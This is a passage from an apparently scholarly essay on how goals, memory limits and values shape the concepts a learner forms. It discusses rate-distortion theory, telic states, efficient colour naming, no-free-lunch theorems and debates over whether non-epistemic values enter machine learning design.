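Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon set out in 1959, gives the size of the smallest memory that keeps mistakes to an acceptable level. It starts from a source X with known probabilities and a loss function that says how bad it is to remember x as y. If Y stands for what the memory gives back, the rate-distortion function is

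R(D) = the minimum of I(X;Y), over all ways of producing Y from X whose expected loss is at most D.

The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Shannon proved that a memory needs at least R(D) bits per item to keep the expected loss down to D, and that codes which handle many items together can come as close to R(D) as we like.

If the loss is 1 for each fair coin toss remembered wrongly, half a bit of storage per toss is enough to keep errors to about 11%. Storing every second toss and guessing the others also takes half a bit per toss, but gets 25% wrong. Good lossy storage therefore involves more than deleting some of the data. The best code depends on the loss function, which the theory takes as given. Log loss, which appears in the bounds for universal induction and in the definition of epiplexity, is only one option.

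A small example shows how much can depend on it. Suppose fruits are red or green and edible or poisonous, with all four combinations equally likely. The learner has one bit of memory for each fruit and must later answer a question about that fruit.

| What the memory holds | Expected loss if only errors about edibility cost 1 | Expected loss if only errors about colour cost 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Edibility (1 bit) | 0 | 0.5 |
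| Colour (1 bit) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both (2 bits) | 0 | 0 |

With one bit, the two loss functions rank the memories in opposite orders, and the fruits' properties don't determine which ranking to use. Two bits can store both attributes, which removes the conflict, so in this example the best representation depends on values only because memory is limited.

Most goals depend on more than one property. If an error about edibility adds a loss of 3 and an error about colour adds a loss of 1, storing edibility gives an expected loss of 0.5 and storing colour gives 1.5. The learner could instead use its one bit to record whether the fruit is both red and edible, which gives an expected loss of 1. If the two errors add equal losses of 1, all three options have an expected loss of 0.5, so the loss function doesn't always determine a single best option.

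There are seven ways to split four kinds of fruit into two groups, and for each split, some loss function makes it the best use of one bit. One such function assigns a loss of 1 for putting a fruit in the wrong group. For a learner with a fixed memory, the loss function can supply the weights that Watanabe could not get from logic.

### Models that only have to predict value

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives numerical rewards and tries to collect as much reward as it can. Such an agent can forget whatever it doesn't need for predicting rewards. In 2002 Pascal Poupart and Craig Boutilier proposed a way to do this, value-directed compression, for agents that cannot observe the full state of their surroundings. The agent replaces its beliefs about its surroundings with a shorter summary. The summary must contain enough information to work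 out the expected reward of each action and, together with the next action and observation, to work out the next summary. By updating the summary repeatedly, the agent can predict its rewards as far ahead as it likes without the information it discarded.

If the dishwashing robot's reward depends only on clean and unbroken dishes, its summary can leave out the colour of a mug's glaze but must include a loose handle, because the handle may come off in a later wash even if it makes no difference to today's.

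In 2020, Christopher Grimm and colleagues applied a similar idea to the agent's model of what its actions do. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a value function measures how good each state is. They defined two models as value equivalent if, for every policy and value function in chosen sets, both models give the same total for the expected immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. The models may differ in all other respects.

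Suppose a mug pushed off the counter is equally likely to break into three pieces or five, and the learner's model always predicts four. The prediction is always wrong, but the model still gives the right expected value for a robot that treats any breakage as equally bad. It also gives the right expected value for an owner whose repair costs rise by the same amount with each extra piece, because the average number of pieces is four either way. It gives the wrong one for an owner who can mend a mug broken into three pieces but not four or five, because it predicts no chance of a repair when the true chance is one half.

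Adding more policies and value functions to the sets can only reduce the number of models that pass. Grimm and colleagues showed that if the sets include every policy and value function, only a perfectly accurate model passes. A learner with limited computing can't learn such a model, so it can't be ready for every purpose, but if its purpose is narrow, it can use a model that is wrong about most things.

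DeepMind's MuZero program, which learned Go, chess, shogi and a set of Atari video games, shows that the narrow approach can work very well. DeepMind trained the program's internal model to predict rewards, good moves and who would win, without requiring it to reproduce the board or the screen. MuZero's success is little evidence that the model's parts resemble a player's concepts, since a model can make these predictions correctly without containing anything a person would recognise as a threat or a fork.

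### Categories made by goals

In both of those approaches, someone describes the possible states of the world and then attaches rewards to them. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose instead that an agent's goal creates the states. They call these telic states, from the Greek word for an end or purpose.

Their example is a walk to the park by any of six routes. If you only want to reach the park, all six are equally good and you can treat them as one. If you also want coffee on the way, you need to distinguish the routes that pass your café from those that don't. Similarly, someone crossing a busy road needs to track the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi on the same road needs to know which cars are free.

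Formally, an experience is a sequence of observations and actions. A goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, and a telic state is a class of distributions that rank equally. In the simplest case, the goal is to have an experience of some desired type, and a distribution ranks higher the more likely it makes that type.

Two distributions will rarely have exactly the same chance of success in a noisy world, so *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024) lets an agent treat them as equal if their chances differ by no more than a small amount ε. But if ε is 0.1, a route with a 50% chance of success counts as equal to one with 58%, and that one as equal to a third with 66%, while the first and third don't count as equal. The rule therefore doesn't divide the routes into separate classes unless someone also fixes the boundaries,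 as Amir and colleagues do in their worked example.

In that example, an agent moves left or right at random along a line for 30 steps. Its goal is to finish in one region and avoid another. Its telic states are the policies that favour the good region by a clear margin, those that favour the bad one, and those that do neither. The agent can change its policy only a little at a time. When the good region moves further away, no single permitted change is enough to make the policy favour it, so the learning algorithm inserts an intermediate state that the agent can reach first. The agent's categories therefore depend on what it can do as well as on its goal. The task is very simple, and the example doesn't show that such an agent would form anything like the concept of a cup.

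Amir and colleagues take the idea behind their theory from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we put different things under one concept because they serve the same purpose. On this view, someone who wants a drink of water may class various objects as cups, though nothing in the objects makes them fundamentally similar. This explains why a china mug and a steel one are both cups, which was difficult to explain with Lewis's natural properties. But it doesn't obviously exclude the sugar bowl, because someone who only wanted a drink could also use the bowl, a jar or perhaps a clean vase. The ordinary boundary of "cup" must therefore come from more particular purposes, including what people expect to find on a tea table.

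A telic state also does less than a concept as defined here, which supports predictions about many things besides success. A telic state groups experiences that are equally good, but knowing that two routes are equally good doesn't tell you which is muddy. Amir and colleagues cite findings that maps of space in the brain change with an animal's goals, and predict that agents using telic states would learn some tasks with rare rewards faster than agents using standard methods. They describe their predictions about the brain as speculative.

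### Colour words

Colour naming is the best-developed test of whether a limited code with a definite purpose yields human categories. People can distinguish a vast number of colours, but every language has a much smaller set of common words for them. Some languages use one word where English has "green" and "blue". In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) asked whether each language uses its limited number of colour words efficiently.

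In their model, a speaker has a colour in mind and says one word, and a listener tries to recover what the speaker meant. The speaker's meaning M is not a single point but a spread of similar colours, centred on the intended one. The model places colours in a standard three-dimensional space in which the distance between nearby colours roughly matches how different they look to people. An ideal listener, who knows exactly how the speaker uses words, hears the word W and forms the best possible guess. An efficient language minimises

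I(M;W) − β × I(W;U),

where U is the colour itself. The term I(M;W) measures the complexity of the vocabulary. Two words that speakers use equally often and without any overlap have a complexity of 1 bit, and four such words have 2 bits. I(W;U) measures how much a word tells the listener about the colour. The number β sets how much accuracy is worth. If β is 1 or less, the best language has one word for everything, and as β grows without limit, every colour gets its own name.

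This method, called the information bottleneck, is rate-distortion theory with a loss function that penalises the listener when their guess differs from what the speaker had in mind.

The data came mainly from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages in non-industrialised societies named the same 330 coloured chips. Zaslavsky and colleagues added English. For each language they chose the best-fitting β, then measured how far the language fell short of the theoretical optimum and how closely its categories resembled those of the optimal system. All the languages came close to the optimum, with values of β only slightly above 1.

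*Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018), a short version of the work, reports results for languages left out of the fitting. The bottleneck's average shortfall was 0.18, compared with 0.70 for an earlier theory that measured complexity by the number of common colour words. The difference between predicted and real categories was 0.18 for the bottleneck and 0.47 for the earlier theory. The bottleneck predicts the gradual category boundaries that speakers have, whereas the earlier theory predicts sharp ones.

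Zaslavsky and colleagues tested whether any sensible set of colour words would look efficient on this measure. For each language, they made 39 artificial variants by shifting all its colour categories around the circle of hues by the same amount. A variant has as many words as the original, and they cover as many chips, but the boundaries fall in different places. In 93% of the languages, the real system achieved a better trade-off than all 39 variants. So the positions of the boundaries matter, and most languages have them in good places for human eyes.

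The result depends on human vision because the model takes its measure of similarity from human perception. We therefore can't use it to predict what a learner with a heat camera would do. The model also requires an estimate of how often people have to communicate each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues made this estimate from the naming data and assumed it was the same for every language. Testing on left-out languages guards against fitting the model to a language's own quirks, but the estimate still came from human speakers. When the researchers treated all colours as equally common, the comparison with the earlier theory came out much the same, although the fit was worse.

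People seem to talk most about the colours of things that stand out, such as ripe fruit, and communities probably differ in which colours they need to mention. If so, two languages could be equally efficient and still draw their colour boundaries differently.

Other researchers have questioned the survey data and the assumption of an ideal listener. *Communication efficiency of color naming across languages provides a new framework* (2020) points out that the survey's instructions were complicated and that its chips mixed up differences in hue with differences in saturation. This criticism concerns the task of choosing the best example of each colour, while the efficiency scores come from the task of naming the chips. But both tasks used the same chips, so the scores describe an odd selection of colours. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) objects that an ideal listener and an error-free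 channel are not always realistic. It also notes that researchers have extended the method beyond colour to pronouns and to names for animals and artefacts.

Data from present-day languages alone can't show that a pressure for efficiency produced them. Better evidence comes from Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire. According to *The evolution of color naming reflects pressure for efficiency*, its colour words changed over four decades while staying close to optimal efficiency, which would be unlikely through drift alone. It is less clear when the pressure acts. Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, describe a dispute about how much languages change as people learn them and how much as people use them.

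Experiments with artificial learners can help test whether efficient colour naming depends on human biology. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks to play a game in which they had to tell colours apart by exchanging symbols. The networks' vocabularies balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do. This depended on the symbols being discrete, and Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient colour naming is a general property of discrete communication and doesn't need specifically human constraints. *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* reports that even very simple reinforcement learners can learn to divide colours near-optimally.

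Two naming systems can, however, have a similar balance of accuracy and complexity but different words. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, looked at both the balance and the words. Their networks learned words from earlier networks, as children learn from adults, and also used the words to communicate. Together the two processes produced efficient systems that resembled human ones, which neither process alone did as clearly. This suggests that a purpose and a limit may not be enough for a learner to reach human concepts, and that how it acquires its categories also affects which efficient solution it reaches.

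### Danks on what there is

Danks (2015), in *Goal-dependence in (scientific) ontology*, argues that our goals affect even our best judgments about what exists, not just which names are convenient. We cannot directly observe which higher-level objects the world contains, so we infer them from our most successful theories. Which theory is most successful depends partly on what we want it to do, so two theories of the same subject could each be the best for some reasonable scientific goal and yet posit incompatible objects.

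He gives two cases. One concerns the regions scientists divide the oceans into. The other uses artificial causal systems, where a scientist has to choose variables for predicting some quantity. The variables that best predict it from observation may differ from those that best predict what happens after an intervention.

For example, steam on the kitchen window, the click of the kettle and a mug near the edge of the counter may occur together just before someone makes tea. A learner that only watches could treat them as signs of one thing, "tea time", and predict well. A robot whose goal is to get tea made sooner needs to distinguish them, because switching on the kettle helps and steaming up the window does not.

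In the fruit example, extra memory removed the conflict. Danks says that his pluralism does not depend on our cognitive limits or values. A defender of a single best representation could reply that a learner with enough memory would keep both sets of variables and use whichever suited the task. That would solve the practical problem, which may be all that matters for prediction. But Danks's argument is about which of two incompatible sets of objects to believe in, and keeping both sets of variables would not settle that.

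The philosopher Philip Kitcher made a similar argument but left open the possibility that one ontology serves all goals best. Danks allows that combining the goals into a single score could also yield a single best ontology, but he knows of no concrete proposal and doubts that there are good grounds for any particular weighting.

De Benedetto (2024) makes the related claim that some theoretical concepts in science belong with what psychologists call goal-derived concepts. The usual everyday example is "things to save from a burning house", such as children, pets and photograph albums, which have little in common apart from that goal.

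### Values in the way we divide possibilities

In the work described so far, the goal comes first and the representation follows from it. Amir and colleagues draw on Sara Aronowitz's philosophical argument that people don't always follow this order. Her argument starts from the way a person divides possibilities when deciding what to do. Someone planning dinner might ask "meat or dairy?" or "spicy or not?", and the choice of question can change what they serve.

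A designer can derive the best representation for an artificial agent from its reward. An agent that has to get out of a hedge maze needs only a flat map, while one that trims the hedges must represent their height. In each case, we can score a representation by the expected reward of the best plan made with it, minus a penalty for the computation it requires. A representation chosen this way reflects the goal without adding other values.

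Aronowitz argues that human divisions don't work like this. Some are common to nearly everyone, such as treating a move from indoors to outdoors as the start of a new event. Others vary with language. French speakers tend to use a new verb when a moving person changes direction, and German speakers often don't. In an experiment where people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began, French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it at a change of direction. Still other divisions are personal. Aronowitz imagines Masha, who has given up the religious law she grew up with but still asks herself "meat or dairy?" when she plans lunch.

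Aronowitz concludes that such divisions are part of what a person values, even when they conflict with the person's stated aims. For example, a man might want to protect birds but always sort windows into single- and double-glazed, never by whether birds can see the coating. On this view, he is partly indifferent to birds. He could become consistent by changing either how he sorts windows or what he wants.

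There is fairly strong evidence that people's categories don't follow neatly from their current goals. The further claim that the categories themselves are a form of valuing is easier to doubt. Aronowitz acknowledges that rebuilding one's categories takes effort, so Masha's question could be a habit that she hasn't found worth replacing. It is also unclear what French speakers would be valuing when they notice that somebody has turned a corner.

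Either reading matters for a learner meant to share our concepts. If we gave it our present goals and it found the most efficient categories for them, it would still lack the categories people keep out of habit, because of their language, or because of aims they no longer have.

### Relative but not arbitrary

Some representations are still better than others for a given goal. Once we fix the source, the limit and the loss function, R(D) is a mathematical quantity, and anyone can be wrong about it. A forager who cares only about poison but uses the single bit to remember colour has made a mistake by the forager's own standard. So has the man with the windows, if he cares about birds. Nearly all the shifted colour vocabularies were also worse than the real ones for the same purpose.

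The choice of goal also matters less when the features relevant to different goals are correlated. In the fruit example, if nine in ten red fruits are edible and nine in ten green ones are poisonous, storing colour gives an expected loss of only 0.1 for someone who cares about edibility, instead of 0.5. If colour predicted edibility perfectly, one bit would serve both goals.

Larger clusters of attributes have a stronger effect. Imagine objects with ten yes-or-no attributes. Each object has either all or none of the first five, and the other five vary independently. The learner can store one bit about an object and must later report one of its ten attributes, each equally likely to be requested. Its expected loss is 0.25 if it stores whether the object has the cluster and 0.45 if it stores one of the independent attributes. Learners with quite different mixtures of goals would still store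 the cluster, unless one of the independent attributes mattered far more to them than the rest.

A solid object is a cluster of this kind. The parts of a mug move together, and its outline gives some indication of its weight and whether it will roll. The video company, the robot's maker and the café owner all benefit from tracking the mug as one thing, though for different reasons.

The argument still depends on which goals we count. The ten attributes allow 64 kinds of object. If we counted every way of dividing those kinds as a goal, all with equal weight, the cluster would lose its advantage, and every bit that splits the kinds into equal halves would do equally well. This is the same as Watanabe's result, with goals in place of predicates. The cluster does better only because our list contains goals that somebody might have, while most of the others would be as odd as wanting to know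 whether an emerald is grue.

A learner that has to act in the same physical world as we do will probably have many goals for which solidity, weight and position matter, which would give it good reason to represent the mug as an object. It is less likely to sort objects into the same kinds as we do. A robot that only cleared and washed dishes could put the mug and the china sugar bowl in one class, because it would lift and wash them in much the same way.

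## Whether designers' values enter the choice of method, 2020 onward

The results on fruit, colour words and telic states all start from a goal that somebody has already stated, so they don't show whether values also enter the choice of learning method. Several philosophers think values do enter that choice. They mean non-epistemic values, which are moral, social or practical aims, rather than epistemic ones such as truth and predictive accuracy. If they are right, a designer can't keep values out of the learning by letting the café owner choose the loss function and then using whichever method learns best. A preference for short programs might then favour some people's concepts before the learner has seen any data.

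### Causes, reasons and terms in the objective

Calling a method "value-laden" can mean several things. In *Values in Machine Learning* (December 2025), Sterkenburg borrows the philosopher Zina Ward's distinction between values that cause a choice and values that are reasons for it. If someone built the kitchen learner because a café kept losing cups, the wish to save money is among the causes of every part of the design. Almost every real system is value-laden in this causal sense, so Sterkenburg sets it aside as trivial.

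Reasons can be motivating or justifying. In Ward's example, a politician votes to expand healthcare benefits for elderly people because he owns a nursing home. The inequalities he cites in public may still justify the vote, even though they are not his motive. Similarly, an engineer might pick a method because it is the only one she knows, and it might still be the most accurate available.

Values can also appear in the formal objective, as numbers the learner uses. If the robot's maker counts a broken mug as nine times worse than a needless wash by hand, anyone who reads the objective can see that judgment. Changing the number changes what the robot does, while the maker's motives affect the robot only through its design.

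### How sure is sure enough

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgments because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis. They must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk. Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024) adapts one of Rudner's examples: an engineer should demand more evidence that a buckle is sound if it is for a seat belt than if it is for trousers.

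Suppose the dishwashing robot assigns probability p to a mug having no crack. Putting the mug in the machine has an expected loss of (1 − p) × a, where a is the loss if a cracked mug breaks. Washing it by hand has an expected loss of p × b, where b is the loss from washing a sound mug by hand unnecessarily. The machine is better when p is greater than a/(a + b). If a is 9 and b is 1, the threshold is 0.9, and if a is 99, it rises to 0.99. Evidence about cracks affects p but not the threshold, which depends only on a and b.

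Johnson applies this to a program that detects human shapes. An accuracy of 70% would be tolerable for switching on office lights, but for a self-driving car it must be nearly perfect.

A common reply, usually credited to a 1956 paper by Richard Jeffrey, is that scientists need not accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.93 has accepted the hypothesis that 0.93 is the right figure, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence is not an act of acceptance. Johnson allows that a program might come closer than a human scientist to reporting probabilities without accepting hypotheses, but points out that most programs in use go on to classify things.

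Universal induction fits Jeffrey's view well because it assigns probabilities without accepting any hypothesis, so the café owner's losses matter only when somebody acts on a prediction. A learner with limited time fits less well, because someone has to decide when to stop searching for better programs. Searching longer takes time and stopping early risks a worse prediction, so when to stop depends partly on how bad an error would be. Because of this inductive risk, values help justify thresholds and stopping times, and designers often write values into the objective as well. But inductive risk gives no reason to think that values determine which hypotheses are simple.

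### The no-free-lunch theorem

A more recent argument starts from a mathematical result that David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in several versions in the 1990s. Take three objects, a mug, a kettle and a sugar bowl, and label each one 1 if it is a cup and 0 if it is not. There are eight possible labellings. A learner sees that the mug has a 1 and the kettle has a 0, and must then label the sugar bowl. Two of the eight labellings fit what it has seen:

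| Mug | Kettle | Sugar bowl | Learner that answers 1 | Learner that answers 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | right | wrong |

Each learner is wrong in one case out of two, so its average error is one half. The same is true whichever two labels the learner sees first, so the average over all eight labellings is also one half. Adding objects makes no difference, because exactly half of the labellings that fit the data give a 1 to any particular unseen object. The no-free-lunch theorem is the general result that if all labellings are equally likely, every learner has an expected error of one half on unseen objects, however many objects it has seen.

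The same is true of predicting sequences. There are eight streams of three binary digits and 128 rules for predicting each digit from the ones before it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, point out that every rule makes no errors on one stream, one error on three streams, two errors on three streams and three errors on one. A rule that predicts that patterns will continue therefore has the same overall record as a rule that predicts that they will break.

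Sterkenburg and Grünwald list Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem as a precursor. Watanabe gave all predicates equal weight, and the later theorem does the same for labellings. The later theorem's conclusion that all learners do equally well on average also depends on counting every error as 1. Under squared error, a learner that answered 1/2 for the sugar bowl would lose 1/4 whichever label was correct, while a learner that answered 0 or 1 would lose 1/2 on average.

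### Dotan's argument and a reply

Dotan (2020), in *Theory choice, non-epistemic values, and machine learning*, uses the theorem to argue that choosing between theories requires non-epistemic values. If we assume nothing about the problem, predictive accuracy gives us no reason to favour one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well. Other epistemic virtues, such as simplicity, then need a justification that does not rely on accuracy, and the theorem makes it hard to give a purely epistemic one. Dotan thinks non-epistemic values are the natural way to fill this gap. She holds that, because the theorem is mathematical, her conclusion applies to every subject and does not depend on human limitations.

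A 2022 reply in Synthese rejected the use of the theorem. Treating all labellings as equally likely is an instance of the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally probable when we have no reason to prefer any of them. The probabilities it yields depend on how we describe the possibilities. For example, with the labels "cup" and "not a cup", the sugar bowl has a probability of 1/2 of being a cup. If we split the second label into "bowl" and "something else" and treat all three labels as equally likely, the probability falls to 1/3. We can't accept both figures without contradiction, but insisting on one list of labels means making an assumption about the problem, and the theorem was supposed to cover the case where we make none.

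This is a good objection to representing ignorance with equal probabilities, but Dotan's argument doesn't depend on them. Sterkenburg notes that it needs only the weaker claim that we cannot choose between hypotheses from data without further assumptions. Other versions of the theorem establish this without assigning probabilities to problems, by showing that every learner that uses only data fails on some problem where another learner succeeds. Putnam's diagonal argument is a result of this kind. The objection also brings back Goodman's difficulty, since the answer about the sugar bowl now depends on the labels we start with.

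Sterkenburg thinks Dotan moves too quickly from the need for assumptions to the need for non-epistemic values. A designer can use a factual belief about the domain, such as that vessels with lids are rarely cups, because she thinks it will make the learner more accurate, and that motive is epistemic. She may be unable to justify the belief fully, but that is the problem of induction, which David Hume raised in the eighteenth century, and moral values do not solve it either. If all labellings were equally likely, a learner that chose its answers on moral grounds would still be wrong about the sugar bowl half the time. Dotan regards her challenge as distinct from Hume's, while Sterkenburg treats the theorem as a more exact statement of the same difficulty.

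Values can nevertheless settle what to answer when the evidence does not. If missing a cup incurs a loss of 3 and a false alarm incurs a loss of 1, a learner facing even odds should answer "cup", for an expected loss of 0.5 instead of 1.5. This is inductive risk again, since the losses justify treating the sugar bowl as a cup but not believing that it is one.

### Evidence that real problems have patterns

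An average over all labellings describes a world in which learning is impossible, because the next label is a fifty-fifty guess however many we have seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace this criticism to a 1995 paper by Rao and colleagues. The earlier counting argument about programs supports the criticism, since it implies that nearly all the labellings in the average have no pattern worth finding. Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2024 that real data are far from uniformly distributed, and that a bias toward low complexity is useful in many domains.

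If so, designers have an epistemic reason to prefer simplicity, which weakens Dotan's argument considerably. This reason would not satisfy a sceptic, who can ask why past success should continue. Wolpert himself agreed that real problems are not uniformly distributed and that this is why some methods do better in practice. He denied only that anyone could formally justify a method without making such an assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that the burden of justification was Wolpert's and that his critics were wrong to accept it, since he had assumed a particular distribution over learning problems without giving a good reason for it. They doubt that such a distribution has a clear meaning.

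A bias that works well in many domains is still far from human concepts. Flicker and repeating tiles have low complexity, and a learner could do well on many datasets without grouping things as people do. People also choose what to record and label, so real datasets reflect some of their interests.

### General rules and supplied assumptions

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main proposal is to separate a general learning rule from the assumptions that someone supplies to it. Their clearest example is empirical risk minimisation. The rule takes a set F of candidate classifiers and n labelled examples, and picks the candidate that makes the fewest errors on the examples. If the examples are independent draws from one source and F is finite, the expected error rate of the chosen classifier exceeds that of the best one in F by at most

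√(ln|F| / 2n),

where |F| is the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, the difference is less than two percentage points, whatever the source.

The reverse rule, which picks the candidate with the most errors, comes as close to the worst classifier in F as the first rule comes to the best. Accuracy is therefore a reason to prefer the first rule. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. If a large collection of objects had random labels, the best and worst candidates would both be wrong about half the time, and the choice of rule would hardly matter. If F contains only bad classifiers for cups, the first rule will find the least bad of them.

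Universal induction also divides into a general rule and a supplied assumption. The rule is to mix predictors, and the assumption is the reference machine, which determines their weights. The rule can be justified in terms of accuracy, without appeal to any moral or social aim, but somebody has to choose the machine. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that justifying a supplied assumption leads back to the problem of induction. They also say that the division is much harder to make in deep learning, where a designer may never write down a clear set of assumptions.

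### Johnson's case against a dividing line

Johnson sets aside the social patterns in training data and the commercial pressures on engineers, and asks whether even a superhuman engineer, free of all such pressure, could design an algorithm without values. She answers that this is impossible for algorithms that people actually use. Some might propose that designers restrict themselves to epistemic values, such as accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, which are on Thomas Kuhn's 1977 list. Johnson develops two arguments against this idea from the work of the philosopher Helen Longino.

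Johnson's justification argument is about which values to use. Kuhn favoured theories that are consistent with accepted ones. Longino proposed novelty as a virtue, because accepted theories have often helped sustain the oppression of women. Choosing novelty for that reason is a political decision, but in Johnson's view so is choosing consistency, because it helps preserve existing arrangements. An engineer who prefers a simple model to a flexible one must also justify that preference, and Johnson expects the justification to soon involve the program's purpose and social setting.

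Sterkenburg replies that the justification for some choices does not depend on the setting. The theorists who proved guarantees for empirical risk minimisation were working on accurate classification in general, and engineers in any setting can rely on their proofs. He accepts that their work was not purely epistemic. They assumed independent examples partly because this makes the mathematics easier, and the assumption is implausible for some real problems. The justification argument therefore makes a reasonable case that values are among the reasons for some choices, but it does not show this for all choices.

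The constitutive argument bears more directly on simplicity. In 1992 the American drug regulator approved the sleeping pill Ambien with the same recommended dose for men and women. The clinical trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism. Twenty years later, research found that women had been taking nearly twice as much as they should, and many still had enough in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson blames a preference for simplicity, which here meant assuming as few kinds of patient as possible, in a society that treated men as the standard. On her account, the preference for simplicity took on the values of the surrounding society, and it would have perpetuated a female standard if society had favoured that instead.

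But a single dose is equally simple whether researchers base it on men, on women or on a balanced sample. So although simplicity can explain why there was one dose, it can't explain why that dose suited men.

A two-part code shows how social values and a preference for simplicity can combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with separate doses for women and men takes 20 more bits to state and saves 0.05 bits on the record of each woman in the trial. It gives the shorter total only if the trial includes more than 400 women. With 100 women, a learner that chose the shortest description would recommend one dose for everybody. Values would have influenced the result through the choice of whom to recruit and through an objective that counted bits instead of road accidents. A preference for simplicity can make the effects of social values worse, because it drops distinctions that matter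 mainly to people who are scarce in the data. This supports a good part of Johnson's argument, but it does not make the preference itself a social value.

### Fairness as part of the problem

Designers can also put values into the objective deliberately. Johnson discusses COMPAS, a program that American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was almost twice as likely to label Black defendants wrongly as future criminals as it was white defendants. Researchers then proved that several reasonable measures of fairness conflict with one another in all but trivial cases. An invented example shows why:

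| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 of 100 | 32 of 100 |
| Reoffenders among those labelled high risk | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Reoffenders among those labelled low risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Others wrongly labelled high risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Reoffenders wrongly labelled low risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

The labels are equally reliable in both groups, but people who will not reoffend are more than three times as likely to get the harmful label if they are in group 1. To equalise that error rate, the designer would have to let the labels' reliability differ between the groups. Whether to equalise reliability or the error rate is a moral question, and a designer can build the answer into the loss function.

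Johnson regards such choices as examples of the assumptions that every inductive method needs. Sterkenburg prefers to treat a fairness measure as part of the problem, since it specifies what a good answer would be. Further assumptions are then needed to find a good answer from limited data. In the kitchen, the café owner's losses are part of the problem, while the assumption that objects persist when out of sight helps to solve it. On this view, a critic of COMPAS can dispute its objective without claiming that every technique behind it expresses a moral view.

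### Reading handwritten digits

Sterkenburg tests his view on a system that Yann LeCun and colleagues described in 1989. It read handwritten digits from postcodes on mail that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. The system took a greyscale image of 16 by 16 pixels and output a digit.

LeCun and colleagues used a convolutional network, which applies the same small feature detectors all over the image. They chose this design partly because they believed that a detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful in others, and that a digit that moves slightly is still the same digit. The design also left the network with fewer adjustable numbers, which improves the theoretical guarantee of accuracy. These reasons are epistemic, and they would apply just as well to other objects, such as a mug moved along a counter.

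Other decisions had more to do with convenience. The training method makes many small adjustments, so it needs an error measure that changes smoothly. The number of misread digits does not, so LeCun and colleagues used squared error. They also had to choose the network's starting values, and nothing they knew about digits clearly showed which choice would be most accurate. Treating mail from Buffalo as representative was a judgment too, and they reported that the network failed on some writing styles missing from its training data.

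Sterkenburg concludes that designers inevitably make judgments involving non-epistemic values when they turn theory into a working system. He also doubts that we can cleanly separate the learning step from the rest of the project. In theory, the loss function is part of the problem statement, but in this case the training method helped determine it.

He leaves open whether convenience belongs with social and ethical values. Convenience is a practical aim, so it counts as non-epistemic here, but choosing squared error because it is easy to work with does not obviously favour anybody's interests. The choice could still affect a learner's concepts, since the loss function influences what a learner with little memory retains. The digit reader is good evidence that practical values influence real designs. The case that moral and social values enter the learning step is weaker, and depends on how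 much the choices in a project affect one another.

### Whether simplicity is itself a value

According to *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, philosophers do not agree on whether metaphysical, epistemic or pragmatic reasons would justify a preference for simplicity. Part of the difficulty is that "simplicity" can refer to different properties.

In the guarantee for empirical risk minimisation, simplicity means having few candidates. Sterkenburg points out that simplicity in this sense is a condition for a provable guarantee of accuracy, not a separate virtue that someone has to value. But the condition does not determine which candidates to include. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, compares straight lines, y = ax + b, with parabolas of fixed width, y = x² + ax + b. Each family has two adjustable numbers, and they are equally complex by the standard measures,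 so only beliefs about the data can favour one over the other. The guarantee also does not explain why very large neural networks, which have far too many adjustable numbers to count as simple in this sense, often generalise well. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) notes that the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin has proposed "a very pure form of Occam's razor" as the guiding principle of a new theory, and that philosophers have yet to assess its justification.

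In universal induction, simplicity means a short description on the reference machine. Muhlstein argues that no description language is inherently simpler than the others. This is mostly a restatement of the difficulty of choosing a natural machine.

Muhlstein thinks simplicity seems objective because people mistake an inherited standard for a fundamental one. In his account, learners inherit expectations from evolution, culture and science, and whatever fits those expectations seems simple. Quine had a similar view of our sense of similarity. This makes simplicity relative to prior belief rather than to moral or social values. Two engineers who want the same thing could disagree about what is simple because they have had different experience.

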